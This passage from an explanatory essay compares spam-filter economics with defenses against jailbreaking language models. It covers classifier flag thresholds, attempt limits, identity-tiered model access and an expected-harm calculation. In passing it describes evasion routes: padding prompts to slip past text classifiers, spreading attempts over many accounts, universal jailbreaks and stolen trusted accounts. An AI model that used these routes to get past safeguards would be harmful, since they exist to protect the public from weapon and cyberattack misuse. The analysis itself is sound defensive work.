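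Banning accounts after one flag would be unfair, though. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, about the rate at which Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged ordinary traffic, almost 10% of honest users would be flagged at least once in 200 requests. If the developer banned accounts at the fourth flag instead, it would still catch 99% of the attackers and would wrongly ban only about 4 in a million honest users.

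These figures assume that errors are independent, but a biology student might trigger the same classifier every day, so a person should review an account before banning it. The classifier's errors on attackers aren't independent either, because someone who finds padding that works can keep using it.

Limits on repeated attempts help in a similar way. In the earlier example of a model that refuses a request 95% of the time, locking the account after three refusals would cut the attacker's chance of success from 64% to 14%. It would also lock out honest users whose requests the model wrongly refuses, so a short delay might be better than a ban. Gmail similarly limits some noncompliant senders temporarily before rejecting their mail.

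Both measures work best against people who search for jailbreaks. Someone who copies a working jailbreak from a friend may need only one attempt. Attackers can also spread their search over many accounts, so that no single account gets enough flags.

Researchers bought 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants for about $5,000, or 4 cents each. They trained classifiers to recognize accounts registered in the same way, and these detected millions more. Only about 58 in every million flagged accounts were mistakes. Immediately afterwards, 90% of newly bought accounts were already suspended when they arrived, but two weeks later only 50% were. A language-model developer would likewise have to keep looking for links between accounts, such as shared payment cards or similar prompts.

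### One model, two levels of access

Checking who users are makes new accounts harder to get and lets a developer apply different safeguards to different users. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes two versions of the same model. Fable 5 has safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 drops some of them, in areas such as cybersecurity, for selected partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered existing safeguards insufficient and had let only a handful of organizations use a Mythos-level model.

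Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the Mythos version.

The arrangement makes false positives less harmful. A developer can set a strict threshold for the public if people who need the blocked answers for their work have another way to get them. Padding a prompt cannot give a Fable account access to Mythos. But the public version's safeguards still judge text, so padding could still get a harmful request past them.

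As with email, you can know who someone is without knowing what they intend. An employee of an approved organization could misuse the model, and so could a thief with that employee's password. Spammers responded to blacklists by using innocent people's computers, and attackers have the same reason to steal trusted accounts.

Identity checks also burden honest users. Independent researchers, students and people without recognized documents may struggle to get approval for legitimate work. Some people will not ask sensitive medical or legal questions under their own names. Monitoring also requires developers to keep conversations. According to legost.in's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic introduced 30-day retention of business customers' traffic for its Mythos-class models.

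Gmail applies its strictest rules only to bulk senders, so someone writing to a friend never has to think about DMARC. Volume is a poor criterion for language models because a single request can be dangerous. Developers could instead require identification only for the most dangerous capabilities, as Anthropic does for the Mythos version.

Account bans and limits on attempts don't work for open-weight models. A spammer with a private mail server still has to get messages past the recipient's provider, but someone running a downloaded model both writes the prompts and controls the system that receives them, so no provider can block them. Account measures can therefore protect only the capabilities that open models lack.

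### One success or millions

A spammer needs millions of deliveries to make a living, while a jailbreaker may need only one answer, so the economics of spam don't carry over to every kind of misuse. The table compares what happens as a defense lets fewer attempts through. The last column assumes 1,000 independent attempts.

| Attempts that get through | Spam revenue, compared with the first row | Chance of at least one jailbreak |
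|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A drop from 1% to 0.1% would ruin most spammers, but a persistent jailbreaker would still be more likely than not to succeed. Gmail's results would fall at or below the second row. If the 15 billion unwanted messages it blocked each day in 2023 were 99.9% of the total, about 15 million a day still got through. Email users can tolerate this because most of those messages do little or no harm.

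The leak rate a developer can tolerate depends on the number of attempts and the harm from each success:

$$\text{expected harm}=\text{attempts}\times\text{leak rate}\times\text{harm per success}$$

A defense with a leak rate of 0.1% is good enough against a million attempts a year to get something that does $10 of damage, because the expected harm is only $10,000. It is far too weak against a hundred attempts to get something that does $1 billion of damage, because the expected harm is $100 million.

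A low rate of failed refusals is tolerable for misuse that resembles spam. Someone who wants a model to write thousands of scam emails, fake reviews or abusive comments needs it to comply repeatedly. Refusals and bans make each one harder to produce, and mail providers, websites and banks have further chances to stop the harm. A low failure rate is also tolerable when the result is a single rude answer, or information that anyone can find with a search engine.

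Even a rare successful attack is intolerable when one answer could supply the missing step in making a weapon that might kill thousands of people, because banning the account afterwards doesn't take the answer back. The risk is lower if the project needs a long series of correct answers, since each request gives the model's developer another chance to notice. But an attacker with a universal jailbreak can get the whole series before the developer notices.

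Many cyberattacks fall in between. Breaking into a company usually takes many steps, so monitoring has time to catch it, and the company can repair a flaw after learning about it. But one working attack on widely used software could do a lot of damage before the repair arrives.

For the most serious harms, the closest counterpart to the three banks may be the companies that sell materials and equipment. Someone with instructions for a weapon still needs these supplies, and the sellers can check their customers. Those checks would work even if the instructions came from an open-weight model, and padding a prompt could not affect them.
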